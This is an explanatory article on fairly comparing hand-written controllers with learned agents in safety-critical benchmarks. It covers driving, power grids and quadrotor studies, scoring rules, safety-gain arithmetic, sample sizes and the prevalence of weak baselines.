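# Simple scripted baselines versus learned agents in safety-critical benchmarks

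## Scripted controllers, learned agents and how benchmarks score them

A controller is the part of an automatic system that turns what the system observes into its next action, such as how hard a car brakes or which power line a grid switches off. Engineers can write a controller's rules by hand or train a model, usually a neural network, to do the job. Researchers compare the two on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks with fixed scoring rules, and many papers report that the learned controller is safer or performs better than a hand-written one. Such a result is hard to interpret if the researchers spent far more time on one controller than on the other. It is still an open question how often the learned controller does better when both receive equal effort.

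*NeuroNCAP* (Ljungbergh, Tonderski and colleagues, 2024) compares a learned agent with a scripted controller in emergency braking. Its simulator renders camera images from recorded drives and adds a car on a collision course. The learned agent is UniAD, a neural network that turns camera images into a planned path, and the scripted controller is a rule of a few lines that uses UniAD's own list of detected objects. The rule keeps the car at constant speed and brakes if an object lies in a corridor that extends 2 metres to each side and as far ahead as the car travels in two seconds (20 metres at 10 metres per second).

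Both versions had the same perception, so only the decision differed. With a stationary car in the lane, the rule crashed in 9.6% of runs and the network's raw plan in 87.8%. But when the other car came head-on or from the side, the rule crashed in every run, while the network's plan crashed in 98.4% of head-on runs and 79.6% of side runs. The rule could not steer, and braking alone can soften a head-on crash but not prevent it.

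### Scripted, learned and hybrid controllers

A *scripted controller* is a program whose decision rules someone wrote as code or formulas, with a few adjustable numbers, such as the 2 metres and the two seconds in the braking rule. "Heuristic" and "rule-based controller" mean the same thing. A *learned agent* is a controller whose behaviour comes from training a model on data or by trial and error. In a *hybrid*, learned and hand-written parts jointly decide the action.

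Scripted controllers and learned agents differ by degree. In *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones*, Look (2026) implemented sixteen textbook driving planners and used random search on driving data to set their cost weights and safety margins. The planners are still scripts, because a person wrote the form of every rule and each number has a plain meaning, such as the penalty for being close to other cars or for discomfort. The tuning is a little like learning, though, since a computer picked the numbers to raise a score.

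*Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos et al., 2024) describes planners in which a hand-written classical method generates candidate paths and a trained model evaluates them and chooses one. The car can only follow paths that the classical method generates.

A scripted step can also come after the learned one. UniAD's standard version passes the network's path to a conventional optimiser, which pushes the path away from predicted obstacles. With this step on, UniAD's crash rate against the stationary car fell from 87.8% to 34.8%. Many planners that the literature calls "learned" contain a scripted step like this.

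*Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026) mixes scripted and learned planning more evenly. A mostly learned planner and a scripted one each propose a path, and a shared check rejects any path that it predicts will cause an at-fault collision within two seconds. A hand-written formula then chooses between the remaining paths. If none remain, the car makes an emergency stop. On the paper's benchmark, each planner alone caused 25 at-fault collisions, and the combination caused 16.

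Other hybrids switch between a scripted rule and a trained agent depending on the situation. In *RL2Grid* (2025), a benchmark for operating power grids, one option is a hand-written rule that does nothing while the load on the lines stays below 95% of capacity. The trained agent acts only above that threshold.

A script can shape a controller without being part of it. *Neuro-Symbolic Drive* (2026) describes a driver trained on examples from scripted planners, excluding runs with collisions or off-road driving. The driver counts as a learned agent, though much of what it learned came from hand-written planners.

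When a hybrid beats a script, the advantage may come from the learned part or from a better script inside the hybrid. Running the hand-written part on its own shows which, and so how to count the win.

### Two ways to train an agent

In *reinforcement learning* (RL), an agent learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. It observes a state, takes an action, receives a reward and adjusts its policy, the mapping from states to actions. Van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai (2025), in *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning*, define the quantity that training tries to raise as the average, over many runs, of the sum

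$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots + \gamma^T r_T$$

Here r_0 is the reward for the first action, r_1 the reward for the second, and so on until the run ends at step T. The discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. RL suits tasks where it is easier to score behaviour than to specify good behaviour.

RL is also difficult to use well. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the agent generates its own training data, so the quality of the data depends on what the agent learned earlier. Results also depend on the hyperparameters, the settings that a researcher fixes before training, such as the size of each learning step. A learned agent therefore has settings that someone has to tune, too.

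*Imitation learning* trains a model to copy recorded expert behaviour, such as human driving. It needs no reward or trial and error, but its errors compound. A small mistake takes the car somewhere the expert never was, where the model has no example to copy, so the next mistake tends to be larger. This gap between the situations in the training data and those the agent meets is called *covariate shift*.

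### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

An *open-loop test* compares the agent's output with a recorded drive, which stays the same whatever the agent proposes. In a *closed-loop test*, the agent's actions determine what it faces next, so one steering error affects the rest of the run.

The choice of test can reverse a ranking. Karnchanachari and colleagues compared two controllers on nuPlan, a large driving benchmark with scores from 0 to 1. One was the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a scripted controller that sets a car's speed from the gap to the car in front. The other was UrbanDriver, a network trained by imitation.

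| Test | IDM (scripted) | UrbanDriver (learned) |
|---|---|---|
| Open loop | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Closed loop, other cars replay the recording | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| Closed loop, other cars react | 0.76 | 0.67 |

The open-loop score measures closeness to a human driver's path, which is what UrbanDriver was trained to match. Karnchanachari and colleagues warn that the last row may instead favour the scripted planner, because the reacting cars also follow a version of IDM. *nuPlan-R* (2025) supports this concern, since scripted planners lost points there once the simulated traffic behaved more realistically. IDM's lead in the middle row does not depend on reacting traffic, but it is only 0.05.

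The closed-loop rows are still better evidence about safety. An open-loop test can detect a planned path that crosses another car, but it cannot show whether the agent would have recovered a second later or made the situation worse. According to *RAD-LAD* (2026), driving research has largely moved to closed-loop simulation, which revealed that many leading learned planners struggle to match the reliability of scripted ones.

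### Putting a number on safety

A benchmark is *safety-critical* if it scores harmful events as well as task success. These events are mostly collisions in driving, falls for walking robots, and blackouts for power grids. Simulated robot tasks often use constraint violations. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) lists several: entering a hazard zone, breaking a speed limit, rising above a set height, touching the ground with the wrong limb, and leaving the permitted area.

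These scores record how often harm occurred in the test, so even a hundred clean runs do not prove that a controller will never break a constraint. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes three kinds of constraint: those a controller provably never breaks, those it keeps with a stated probability, and those whose violation only carries a penalty.

Researchers usually combine safety and performance in one of two ways.

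**A separate count.** The benchmark reports reward and harm as two numbers. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argue for this, because a single reward forces the designer to guess how large a penalty for danger should be. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large the agent may learn nothing. By default their benchmark charges a cost of 1 for every time step with an unsafe event. An agent that exceeds the permitted total ranks below every agent that stays within it. Tomilin and colleagues set the limit at 25 per run and give the win to the safe agent with the highest reward. Take three invented agents:

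| Agent | Average reward | Average cost | Within the limit of 25? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 60 | No |
| B | 22 | 24 | Yes |
| C | 15 | 3 | Yes |

Agent A has the highest reward but ranks last. Agent B ranks first, although it causes eight times as much harm as C. With two more unsafe steps per run, B would have ranked below C. Such a ranking depends heavily on the limit, so it is useful to read the raw costs alongside the ranking.

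nuPlan scores each scenario by multiplying two parts. The first is a product of gates for serious failures: at-fault collisions, leaving the road, driving against traffic and making too little progress. Each gate is 1 if the planner avoids that failure and can fall to 0, which makes the whole scenario score 0. The second part is a weighted average of time to collision (weight 5), progress along the route (5), keeping to the speed limit (4) and comfort (2). The planner's final score is the average over all scenarios.

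Suppose planner X drives perfectly in 90 of 100 scenarios and has a crash that closes the gate in the other 10. Its score is 0.90. Planner Y never crashes but covers only half the expected distance, with full marks on everything else. Each of its scenarios scores

$$\frac{5 \cdot 1 + 5 \cdot 0.5 + 4 \cdot 1 + 2 \cdot 1}{16} \approx 0.84$$

Y passes the progress gate, which according to *Shift & Drift* (2026) requires only 20% of the expert's progress. X still ranks higher, even though it crashes ten times and Y never crashes, and it would stay ahead with fifteen crashes. A crash reduces the score for that scenario to zero but lowers the average only slightly.

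*Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (2026) tests a planner on 36 routes with and without a term that rewards forward progress. Removing the term cut collisions from 10 to 2, and from 3.18 to 0.79 per kilometre. The combined driving score also fell, from 63.6 to 53.1, because the car completed less of its routes. Which version ranks higher therefore depends on the metric used.

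Some benchmarks soften the zero. *Neuro-Symbolic Drive* grades its scripted teachers with a plain weighted sum in which the collision term has a weight of 0.35, so a run that loses only that term keeps 0.65. Ljungbergh and colleagues give 5 points for avoiding the crash and otherwise

$$4 \cdot \max(0,\ 1 - v_i/v_r)$$

where v_i is the impact speed and v_r the impact speed if the car had done nothing. A crash at half the reference speed earns 2 points. In the head-on scenarios this changes the picture a good deal. By crash rate the braking rule (100%) looks marginally worse than the raw network (98.4%), but by points it is far ahead, 1.80 to 0.10, since it at least slowed down.

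### What a baseline is for

A *baseline* is the method that researchers compare a new method against. They often use scripts as baselines, for various reasons.

One reason to include a scripted baseline is to set a floor for scores. In power-grid competitions, the floor is an agent that never acts, which scores 0 by definition, while finishing every scenario is worth 80. On one such test in *Learning Topology Actions for Power Grid Control* (2025), a greedy script that looks only for the best immediate action averaged 37.9, and more elaborate agents scored between 37 and 41. These results show that the grid needed intervention, but they provide almost no evidence about whether it needed learning, because the greedy script did nearly as well as the more elaborate agents.

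A baseline can also represent current practice, the best method a competent engineer would use today. IDM is a reasonable minimum standard for a driving planner, but it poorly represents what scripts can do. In the results that Le Large and colleagues collected for closed-loop driving among reacting cars, IDM scores 77.3 on a scale of 0 to 100, and a learned planner, Diffusion Planner, scores 82.4. PDM-Closed, a script that runs IDM at five target speeds and three positions in the lane and keeps the best result, scores 92.1. Comparing Diffusion Planner only with IDM could therefore give the false impression that learning outperforms scripts on this benchmark.

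The third use is as a control for tuning effort. If researchers try hundreds of settings for their agent and one for the script, the difference in score reflects both the method and the length of the search. Equal tuning separates the two by adjusting both controllers on the same objective, with the same task data and information, and stating the effort spent on each. Even a well-meant comparison can fall short of this. *Look* tuned the sixteen planners on one driving dataset and then moved them, unchanged, to a different simulator where each run starts at walking pace. One family of planners barely accelerated and finished little of the route. Its low score may reflect weights tuned for the other dataset as much as the method.

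A *weak baseline* is one that performs worse than it could because researchers chose or tuned it poorly, or gave it less information than the method it is compared with. Extra information can also favour the script. The simulator gives PDM-Closed the exact position of every car and a detailed map, while a network working from camera images has to infer both. This is *privileged information*, meaning information that a deployed system would not have.

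Whether a baseline is weak depends on the claim it has to support. Ljungbergh and colleagues used their braking rule to find out whether UniAD crashed because it failed to detect the stationary car. The rule is close to ideal for that purpose because it used the same detections and usually stopped in time, which showed that the fault lay in UniAD's planning. It would be a weak baseline if it were the only scripted controller in a comparison of driving safety, because a planner that can steer could beat it in every head-on scenario without having learned anything.

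## Tuning both sides equally: the quadrotor study

A quadrotor is a drone with four fixed rotors. It steers by tilting, so that part of its thrust pushes it sideways. A common test is trajectory tracking, in which the drone must follow a moving target point. By 2025 it was close to accepted wisdom that RL did this better than hand-written controllers. In *Leveling the Playing Field*, Kunapuli, Welde and colleagues (2025) suspected that earlier papers had compared well-trained networks with poorly prepared scripts. When they tuned both on the same terms, the average rewards were within 6% of each other.

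All the experiments ran in simulation, on a plain quadrotor and on one with a rigid arm whose tip has to follow the target. In the tracking task, the target moves along a Lissajous curve, a smooth looping path in which each coordinate swings back and forth at its own rate. In the hovering task, the target stays still and the drone starts up to 2 metres away from it along each axis.

### The script and its eight numbers

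The scripted side is a *geometric controller*, a design that dates from around 2010. It consists of two loops. The position loop works out which acceleration would bring the drone back to its target:

$$a_{des} = -K_p(p - p_d) - K_v(v - v_d) + g z + a_d$$

Here p and v are the drone's position and velocity, p_d and v_d are those of the target, g is gravity and z points straight up. (The paper prints the gravity term with a factor of mass and the opposite sign; this is the usual form.) The K_p term acts like a spring between the drone and the target, and the K_v term acts like a damper. If K_p is 4 and the drone matches the target's velocity but is half a metre behind, the loop commands a forward acceleration of 2 m/s² in addition to the upward acceleration that offsets gravity.

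The rotors can only push along the drone's axis, so the drone has to lean by about 11.5 degrees to produce that acceleration. The attitude loop derives the required orientation from a_des and the desired heading, compares it with the actual orientation, and corrects the difference with another spring (K_R) and damper (K_ω). The controller then uses the drone's mass and inertia to convert the results into a total thrust and three turning moments.

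The last term in the formula, a_d, is the target's own acceleration. It is a *feedforward* term, which means it depends on where the target is going and acts even when there is no error. The attitude loop has matching terms for how fast the drone should be turning. Without feedforward, the controller corrects a drone on a curve only after it has fallen behind.

There are four kinds of gain for each of three axes, or twelve gains in total. Kunapuli and colleagues used the same values for both horizontal axes, which left eight to tune.

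### The network and the reward

The learned agent outputs the same thrust and moments, but computes them with a neural network that has three layers of 256 units. Kunapuli and colleagues trained it with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used RL algorithm that changes the policy in small updates. The agent has 275,717 adjustable weights, including those of a second network that estimates future reward during training. Training took 200 million simulated steps across 4,096 drones flying in parallel, and about half an hour on one graphics card.

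Per second of flight, the reward is

$$15\,e^{-\|p-p_d\|/\delta} - 4\,|\psi-\psi_d| - 0.05\,\|v-v_d\| - 0.01\,\|\omega-\omega_d\|$$

where ψ is the heading and ω the rate of turning. Perfect tracking earns 15. The tolerance δ sets how quickly the reward falls with distance, and it shrank from 0.8 to 0.1 during training. At 0.8, a drone 10 cm off target keeps 88% of the position reward; at 0.1 it keeps 37%. Kunapuli and colleagues found this schedule key to getting a network that flies fast and still settles close to the target.

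### Three asymmetries in earlier comparisons

Kunapuli and colleagues checked twelve earlier papers for three kinds of unequal treatment. The first is in the objective. Researchers train a network to maximise a precise reward, but often adjust a script's gains by hand until the drone flies well enough. The second is in the task data. Researchers commonly tune the gains near hover, where a mistake is less likely to destroy the drone, and then test them on fast paths. The third is in the information about the coming trajectory, when the network receives the target's future path but the script lacks its feedforward terms.

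Four of the twelve papers compared an RL controller with a geometric one, and in all four only the network had been optimised for the objective. But the other two asymmetries were less common than the paper's argument implies. In its survey table, they appear only in the comparison for DATT, a learned tracker from 2023. In the other three comparisons, neither controller had tracking data or a view of the path.

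To treat both sides alike, Kunapuli and colleagues tuned the geometric controller's eight gains to maximise the same reward used to train the network. They used Optuna, a program that chooses which settings to try next based on the results of earlier trials. They tuned the geometric controller and trained the network on the same family of trajectories, and gave both the next ten waypoints. The network took the waypoints as direct input, while the geometric controller used them to estimate the derivatives in its feedforward terms.

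Undoing one correction at a time shows how much each is worth. These are the tracking results for the vehicle with an arm:

| Controller | Average reward | Position error (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric, all corrections | 13.79 | 0.136 |
| Geometric, tuned on hovering | 13.70 | 0.153 |
| Geometric, gains set by hand | 13.49 | 0.167 |
| Geometric, no feedforward | 11.94 | 0.318 |
| Geometric, integral term instead of feedforward | 11.52 | 0.350 |
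| Network, all corrections | 13.62 | 0.117 |
| Network, trained on hovering | 13.49 | 0.172 |
| Network, no future waypoints | 11.56 | 0.406 |

Knowing the path matters far more than anything else here. Without it, the script does 1.9 points worse and the network 2.1 points worse. If Kunapuli and colleagues had shown the waypoints only to the network, it would have led by 1.7 points. When both have the waypoints, the script leads by 0.17. Some earlier papers replaced feedforward with an integral term, which reacts to accumulated past error, and that did worse than using neither.

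Automatic tuning of the gains added only 0.30 points to the script's score, but this changed the winner: the network, at 13.62, beat the hand-tuned script and lost to the optimised one. Tuning made more difference in hovering, where it raised the script's score from 12.95 to 13.72, though the network still scored higher, at 13.92. The gain from automatic tuning will differ from lab to lab because it depends on who did the hand tuning.

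### Who wins after the corrections

| Vehicle and controller | Average reward (of 15) | Position error (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor, network | 14.20 ± 0.48 | 0.119 ± 0.05 |
| Quadrotor, geometric | 13.45 ± 1.61 | 0.158 ± 0.20 |
| Quadrotor with arm, network | 13.62 ± 1.28 | 0.118 ± 0.05 |
| Quadrotor with arm, geometric | 13.79 ± 1.28 | 0.136 ± 0.10 |

The ± values are standard deviations over 1,000 test flights. In the text, Kunapuli and colleagues conclude that the geometric controller outperforms RL on the reward. Their results support this only for the vehicle with an arm, where the controller's lead of 0.17 is far smaller than the spread between flights. On the plain quadrotor the network leads by 0.75, and its position error is lower on both vehicles. Their conference abstract goes further and rates geometric control "on par or better than RL in most practical settings". The project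 page for *Leveling the Playing Field* declares no clear winner, which fits the table best.

The position error is a root mean square over the whole flight, so it doesn't show how differently the two controllers fly. After a large initial error, the network approaches the target faster but then stays slightly off it. The geometric controller takes longer and ends up with almost no error. The network therefore has the advantage in a short test but loses it to the geometric controller in a long one.

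Speed counts for more in ball catching, where the vehicle has to get its arm under a thrown ball in time:

| Time available (s) | 0.79 | 1.09 | 1.53 | 1.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 65% | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Network that sees only the drone's centre of mass | 72% | 75% | 85% | 94% |
| Geometric | 30% | 37% | 49% | 97% |

The scripted geometric controller works from the drone's centre of mass, while the main network sees the arm tip directly. This difference explains little of the gap, since the network in the middle row, which was also limited to the centre of mass, still caught far more balls than the script in the three harder settings. Kunapuli and colleagues suspect the gap comes from the script's structure, in which the position loop acts only through the attitude loop. That is plausible, and the network's advantage would then matter in drone racing too. But they had tuned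 both controllers for hovering. By their own standard, a fair test would tune the script's gains for catching, and nobody knows how many balls it would catch then.

### When the drone differs from the simulator

A controller tuned in simulation has to cope with a real drone that is slightly heavier or weaker than the simulated one. Kunapuli and colleagues drew the plain quadrotor's mass, inertia and thrust-to-weight ratio from a range of 20% around their nominal values, and let both sides tune under this variation. The network averaged 13.56 and the geometric controller 12.16, so the gap nearly doubled, from 0.75 to 1.40. The geometric controller computes its thrust from an assumed mass, and eight gains can only partly make up for a wrong one. (The project page calls the geometric controller the more robust of the two in this test, which contradicts the paper's results.)

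A different kind of mismatch gave the opposite result. The basic simulator lets rotors change speed instantly and without limit. Kunapuli and colleagues took controllers tuned on it and tested them in one with motor lag and thrust limits. The geometric controller still scored 12.7, but the network fell to 2.9, probably because it had learned to switch abruptly between extreme commands, which real motors cannot follow. A network trained with the realistic motors scored 13.1, again slightly ahead of the geometric controller.

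These results are hard to combine into one safety ranking. The network handled variation better when its training had covered it, but failed badly when the simulator left out something important. The script lost some performance in both cases but never failed badly. How much each result matters depends on how well the engineers know their drone. Kunapuli and colleagues flew no real drone, studied a single family of tasks, and did not rerun the earlier papers' experiments. Their results show that the asymmetries are large enough to produce a false RL win, but not how much they contributed to any particular published win.

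### How bad an untuned script can be

Research on scripted controllers alone supports the suspicion about hand-set gains. In *TACO*, Sanghvi, Folk and colleagues (2025) tuned a geometric controller, which also has eight gains, separately on four versions of one path, from slow to very fast. They then tested each set of gains on all four versions. On the fastest, the controller missed the target by 0.75 metres with gains tuned on the slow version, compared with 0.28 metres with gains tuned for that speed. On the slow version, the gains tuned for the fastest were seven times less accurate than those tuned for the slow one.

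This effect of task data is much larger than the 0.10 points that Kunapuli and colleagues measured. Theirs was probably smaller because the drone in their hovering task starts up to 2 metres from the target, so controller gains tuned on that task already move it quickly. Gains tuned on a gentle hover test would presumably have done worse.

Sanghvi and colleagues also counted failures, which they defined as straying more than 5 metres from the path. On 50 demanding paths, the controller failed 11 times with gains that a practitioner had set by hand and once with gains optimised for each path. The single failure is a best case, because the optimiser could simulate each test path exactly before choosing gains. TACO, a hybrid that does not need to simulate the path beforehand, also failed once. Its trained network predicts how well different gains will do over the next second, and the drone switches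 to the best ones twice a second. On a real drone with a simpler controller, TACO cut the average error by 5 cm compared with hand-tuned gains.

Tuning can also change how scripted controllers rank against each other. Dao, Nguyen and Le (2026), in *How Tuning, Reference Preview, Actuator Modeling, and Fallback Policies Change Quadrotor Controller Comparisons*, simulated four scripted quadrotor controllers, first with fixed settings from earlier work and then with the best of twelve candidate settings each. The sliding-mode controller, which pushes the drone firmly towards a set relation between position error and speed, came last with its fixed settings, with an average error of 1.11 metres. Tuning cut that error to 0.12 metres and moved the controller into first place, so the fixed version would have been a very weak baseline.

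### What equal effort could mean

Giving two controllers the same reward and waypoints is easy, but equal tuning effort is harder to define when one controller has eight numbers to adjust and the other has a whole network.

The simplest rule is to give each side the same number of trials. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (Dahl, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) uses this rule in AlgoPerf, a competition between methods for training neural networks. Each entry gets 20 trial settings per task, and the organisers repeat the search five times and take the median result. This works because a trial is much the same for every entry. For a drone, equal trials would give the network far more computation than the script, because one trial of the script is a batch of test flights with fixed gains, while one trial of the network is a full training run that sets 275,717 weights.

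Giving the script as much computation as the network goes too far the other way. If a test flight lasts ten seconds, or 500 control steps, the network's 200 million training steps equal 400,000 flights, enough to test 400 sets of gains on 1,000 flights each. A script with eight gains may stop improving long before that. When Dao and colleagues increased the number of candidates from 12 to 48, no controller's average error changed by more than 2 cm, and the ranking stayed the same. A reasonable rule is therefore to tune each side until further search stops helping, and to publish scores for several amounts of search so readers can check that it has.

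Even then, the search range can decide the result. Dao and colleagues gave one of the sliding-mode controller's gains a wider range than the other settings. On 50 fresh test flights, the tuned controller had an error of 0.128 metres, against 0.231 for the next best script. When that gain had the same range as the rest, the error was 0.228, almost the same as the next best script's. Dahl and colleagues found a similar effect when they tuned one training method over two search ranges, one inside the other. With 20 trials, the narrow range gave better results on all eight of their tasks, because the trials covered the wide range too sparsely. They conclude that the tuning procedure, including its search range, is part of the method. On this view, an experiment can compare only particular tuned versions of "RL" and "geometric control", not the two approaches in general.

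Expert hours are closer to what a company pays for, but they are almost impossible to count. The geometric controller's formulas came from years of other people's work. The network benefited from earlier RL research, which also supplied the form of the reward used to judge both sides. Dahl and colleagues add that a researcher who tries many ideas and publishes the one that worked has tuned it, even without reporting any tuning. The price of an expert hour is also changing, now that AI coding agents can write and tune scripts.

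Information is the easiest of these to equalise, and it had the largest effect in the quadrotor study. Dao and colleagues found the same with a controller that plans half a second ahead. Tuning lowered its error from 0.385 to 0.370 metres, and adding information about the path ahead lowered it to 0.268. But tuning mattered most for their sliding-mode controller, so a fair comparison needs to equalise both tuning and information.

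By this standard, the quadrotor study is strong on information and objective but weaker on effort. It reports the network's training budget but not how many settings Optuna tried for the script. Two of its results suggest that the search was not thorough. In hovering, the script scored 9.96 with an integral term and 13.76 without it, although setting the integral gain close to zero should have made the scores about equal. In the realistic simulator, gains tuned there scored slightly lower than gains tuned in the simple simulator. The geometric controller could probably do a little better than the paper reports.

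### Another training run, another network

Patterson and colleagues distinguish an algorithm from the agents it produces. Two runs of PPO with identical settings start from different random weights and collect different experience, so they produce different networks. The ± values in the quadrotor study describe how much one controller's flights vary, and 1,000 flights are enough to estimate its average reward to within about 0.05 points. Those flights do not show how another network trained the same way would score.

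A learned agent's performance can vary a great deal between training runs. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained PPO 100 times on each of 59 simulated control tasks, changing only the random seed. On one task, swinging a pendulum upright, about 30% of the runs failed. All the failed runs fell below the range usually reported, the mean plus or minus one standard deviation. A researcher who trains five networks on such a task has about a one in six chance of seeing no failure.

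Tanaka and Mahmood use a better measure, the gap between the 5th and 95th percentiles of runs as a share of the possible score. For PPO, this gap averaged 29% over 21 tasks that all four tested algorithms could at least partly learn. Even the steadiest algorithm, TD-MPC, which also learns a model of its environment, had a gap of 12%.

The network leads by 5% of the maximum reward on the plain quadrotor, and the script leads by about 1% on the vehicle with an arm. Training on the quadrotor may well be steadier than on Tanaka and Mahmood's tasks, since they trained in one simulated environment at a time and Kunapuli and colleagues trained in 4,096. But a new seed could easily reverse a 1% lead.

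A bad training run matters less if someone can test the network and discard it before it flies. But picking the best of several networks is a form of tuning, so the script should get the same number of attempts, and both then need fresh test flights. Luck affects scripts too. The sliding-mode controller with its fixed settings completed all 50 of Dao and colleagues' original test flights but lost control in 2 of the 50 fresh ones.

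## What a weak baseline does to a reported safety gain

Researchers often sum up a safety result as one percentage, the *safety gain*:

$$G = 1 - \frac{r_{new}}{r_{base}}$$

Here r_new is the rate of harmful events with the new method and r_base is the rate with the baseline. A gain of 0% means no improvement, and a gain of 100% means the new method caused no harm in the test. Because r_base is in the denominator, a badly tuned baseline raises the gain even if the new method stays the same.

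In a hypothetical example, a driving script with its default settings collides 10 times in 1,000 simulated runs. The same script collides 4 times after tuning, and a learned agent collides 3 times.

| Comparison | Safety gain |
|---|---|
| Learned agent against untuned script | 1 − 3/10 = 70% |
| Learned agent against tuned script | 1 − 3/4 = 25% |
| Tuned script against untuned script | 1 − 4/10 = 60% |

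The agent has seven fewer collisions than the untuned script, but tuning the script removes six on its own. A researcher who tests only the untuned script would correctly calculate a 70% gain but miss that the agent has just one fewer collision than the tuned script.

Tuning leaves 40% of the baseline's collisions and learning leaves 75% of those, so together they leave 0.40 × 0.75 = 0.30, or 30%. Readers can use the same arithmetic to correct a published figure. If they suspect that tuning would have halved the baseline's collisions, a reported gain of 70% shrinks to 1 − 0.30/0.50 = 40%. Very large gains shrink less, so under the same assumption a reported gain of 95% falls only to 90%.

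### How many collisions a comparison needs

The 25% gain in the example rests on a difference of one collision, with four for the tuned script and three for the agent. If the two are equally safe, each of the seven collisions is equally likely to come from either one, and 4 to 3 is the most even split possible. An exact 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the agent's collision rate to the script's runs from 0.11 to 4.4, so the agent might collide a ninth as often as the script or more than four times as often.

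Even 10 against 3 is weak evidence. Two equally safe controllers would produce a split at least that uneven about 9% of the time, which is above the usual 5% threshold. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 10 and 3 per thousand, a researcher needs about 2,100 runs with each controller. Detecting a difference between 4 and 3 per thousand takes about 55,000 runs with each. A strong baseline therefore shrinks the gain and greatly increases the number of runs needed to detect it.

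Running both controllers on the same scenarios helps. If the agent's three collisions all occur in scenarios where the untuned script also collides, their outcomes differ in seven scenarios, and the agent does better in all seven. Luck alone would produce that result less than 2% of the time. Pairing can't establish a difference between the agent and the tuned script, because at best their outcomes differ in one scenario. All of these figures describe one trained network, and another training run could give a different collision rate.

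When an agent has no collisions in testing, the formula gives a gain of 100% whether the test had ten runs or a thousand, even though the agent's true collision rate may be above zero. If that rate is p, the chance of n clean runs is (1 − p)^n, or roughly e^(−pn), which falls below 5% once pn exceeds 3. A rate as high as about 3/n is therefore still plausible after n clean runs. For 1,000 runs, that is 3 per 1,000, the same rate as the agent in the example.

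The robotaxi company Waymo compares its crash rates with an estimate for human drivers, and lists 100% fewer serious-injury crashes for Los Angeles, Austin and the Atlanta area. In an earlier release, Waymo had no crashes in Los Angeles or Austin in which its own car's airbags opened, while the human benchmarks were 0.95 per million miles in Los Angeles and 2.07 in Austin. By the 3/n rule, Waymo would need about 3.2 million miles without such a crash in Los Angeles, and 1.4 million in Austin, to rule out a human-level rate. Waymo left both cities out of that release's chart of percentage differences because it had not driven enough there for a statistically significant result.

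### Comparing at equal speed

A script can also lower its collision rate by driving slowly, and so can a learned planner. Halving the speed cuts the braking distance to a quarter and gives everyone more time to react. In the 36-route test described earlier, removing the learned planner's reward for progress gave a safety gain of 80% per route and 75% per kilometre. Neither figure shows that the planner became better at avoiding collisions at a given speed.

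Dividing collisions by distance corrects for unfinished routes but not for caution, and dividing by time can make the comparison worse. EU Regulation 2022/1426 sets its accident target per hour of driving, and *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) explains that this avoids the influence of speed. But when two controllers drive the same route, dividing by time introduces that influence. Suppose each collides once in 1,000 trips of 10 km. A car that averages 50 km/h then collides once in 200 hours, and a car that averages 25 km/h once in 400 hours. The slower car looks twice as safe per hour, although a passenger faces the same risk on each trip.

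A better method is to compare controllers' collision rates at the same speed. For each controller, the researcher picks one setting that trades speed against caution, tests several values of it on the same scenarios, and plots collision rate against average speed to get a *safety-performance curve*. For a script, the setting could be the target speed or the gap to the car in front. For a learned agent, it could be the size of the collision penalty in the reward, though each value requires a new training run. An agent that takes a target speed as an input can be tested at different speeds without retraining. Ideally, the researcher also retunes the other settings at each point, so that the curve shows the lowest collision rate the controller can achieve at that speed.

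These invented curves assume enough runs to make chance differences negligible:

| Average speed (km/h) | Script, collisions per 1,000 runs | Learned agent, collisions per 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 2 |
| 25 | 2 | 3 |
| 30 | 5 | 4 |
| 35 | 12 | 6 |

A researcher who tests the script at 35 km/h and the agent at 25 km/h finds 12 collisions against 3 and reports a 75% safety gain from learning, even though the script is safer than the agent at 25 km/h. Another who tests the script at 20 km/h and the agent at 35 km/h finds 1 collision against 6 and concludes that the script is far safer, even though the agent has half as many collisions as the script at 35 km/h. Lowering the script's speed from 35 to 20 km/h reduces its collisions by 92%, with no change to the script itself.

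The curves cross between 25 and 30 km/h, so which controller is safer depends on how fast the car has to go. If one curve lay below the other throughout, its controller would be safer at any speed in the range. Often the learned agent is available only as a finished network with no setting to vary. A researcher can still draw the script's curve, which requires only test runs, and see whether the agent's point lies above or below it.

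### How common weak baselines are

Researchers in other fields have counted weak baselines. The most detailed count concerns partial differential equations, which describe fluids and many other physical systems. Standard numerical solvers approximate their solutions, and researchers train neural networks to do so faster. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, set two rules for a fair comparison:

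- Compare the two methods at equal accuracy or equal running time. A standard solver can also run faster if it uses a coarser grid, so a quick but rough network should face a quick but rough solver.
- Compare with an efficient numerical method for the problem at hand, since solvers can differ in speed by orders of magnitude.

The equal-accuracy rule does the same job as comparing drivers at equal speed, and McGreivy and Hakim likewise recommend plotting cost against accuracy.

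McGreivy and Hakim found 82 articles that compared the speed of a learned solver for fluid equations with that of a standard one. The learned solver was faster in 76 of them. Of those, 60 (79%) broke at least one rule for a fair comparison, 2 possibly did, and 14 used a strong baseline. The articles with strong baselines tended to report smaller improvements. McGreivy and Hakim marked a rule as satisfied when they were unsure, so the true share that broke one may be higher.

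They also repeated the comparisons from ten of the articles, using stronger baselines. In seven cases, the standard solver beat the learned one. Lu and colleagues had reported a learned solver 24 times faster than the standard method, but it was 10 times slower than a better standard method. Li and colleagues had reported a learned solver up to 1,000 times faster, and it was still 7 times faster than the stronger baseline. A learned method that was tested against a weak baseline may therefore still beat a strong one. The seven-in-ten result is not an estimate for the whole field, because the replications concentrated on highly cited articles about simple problems.

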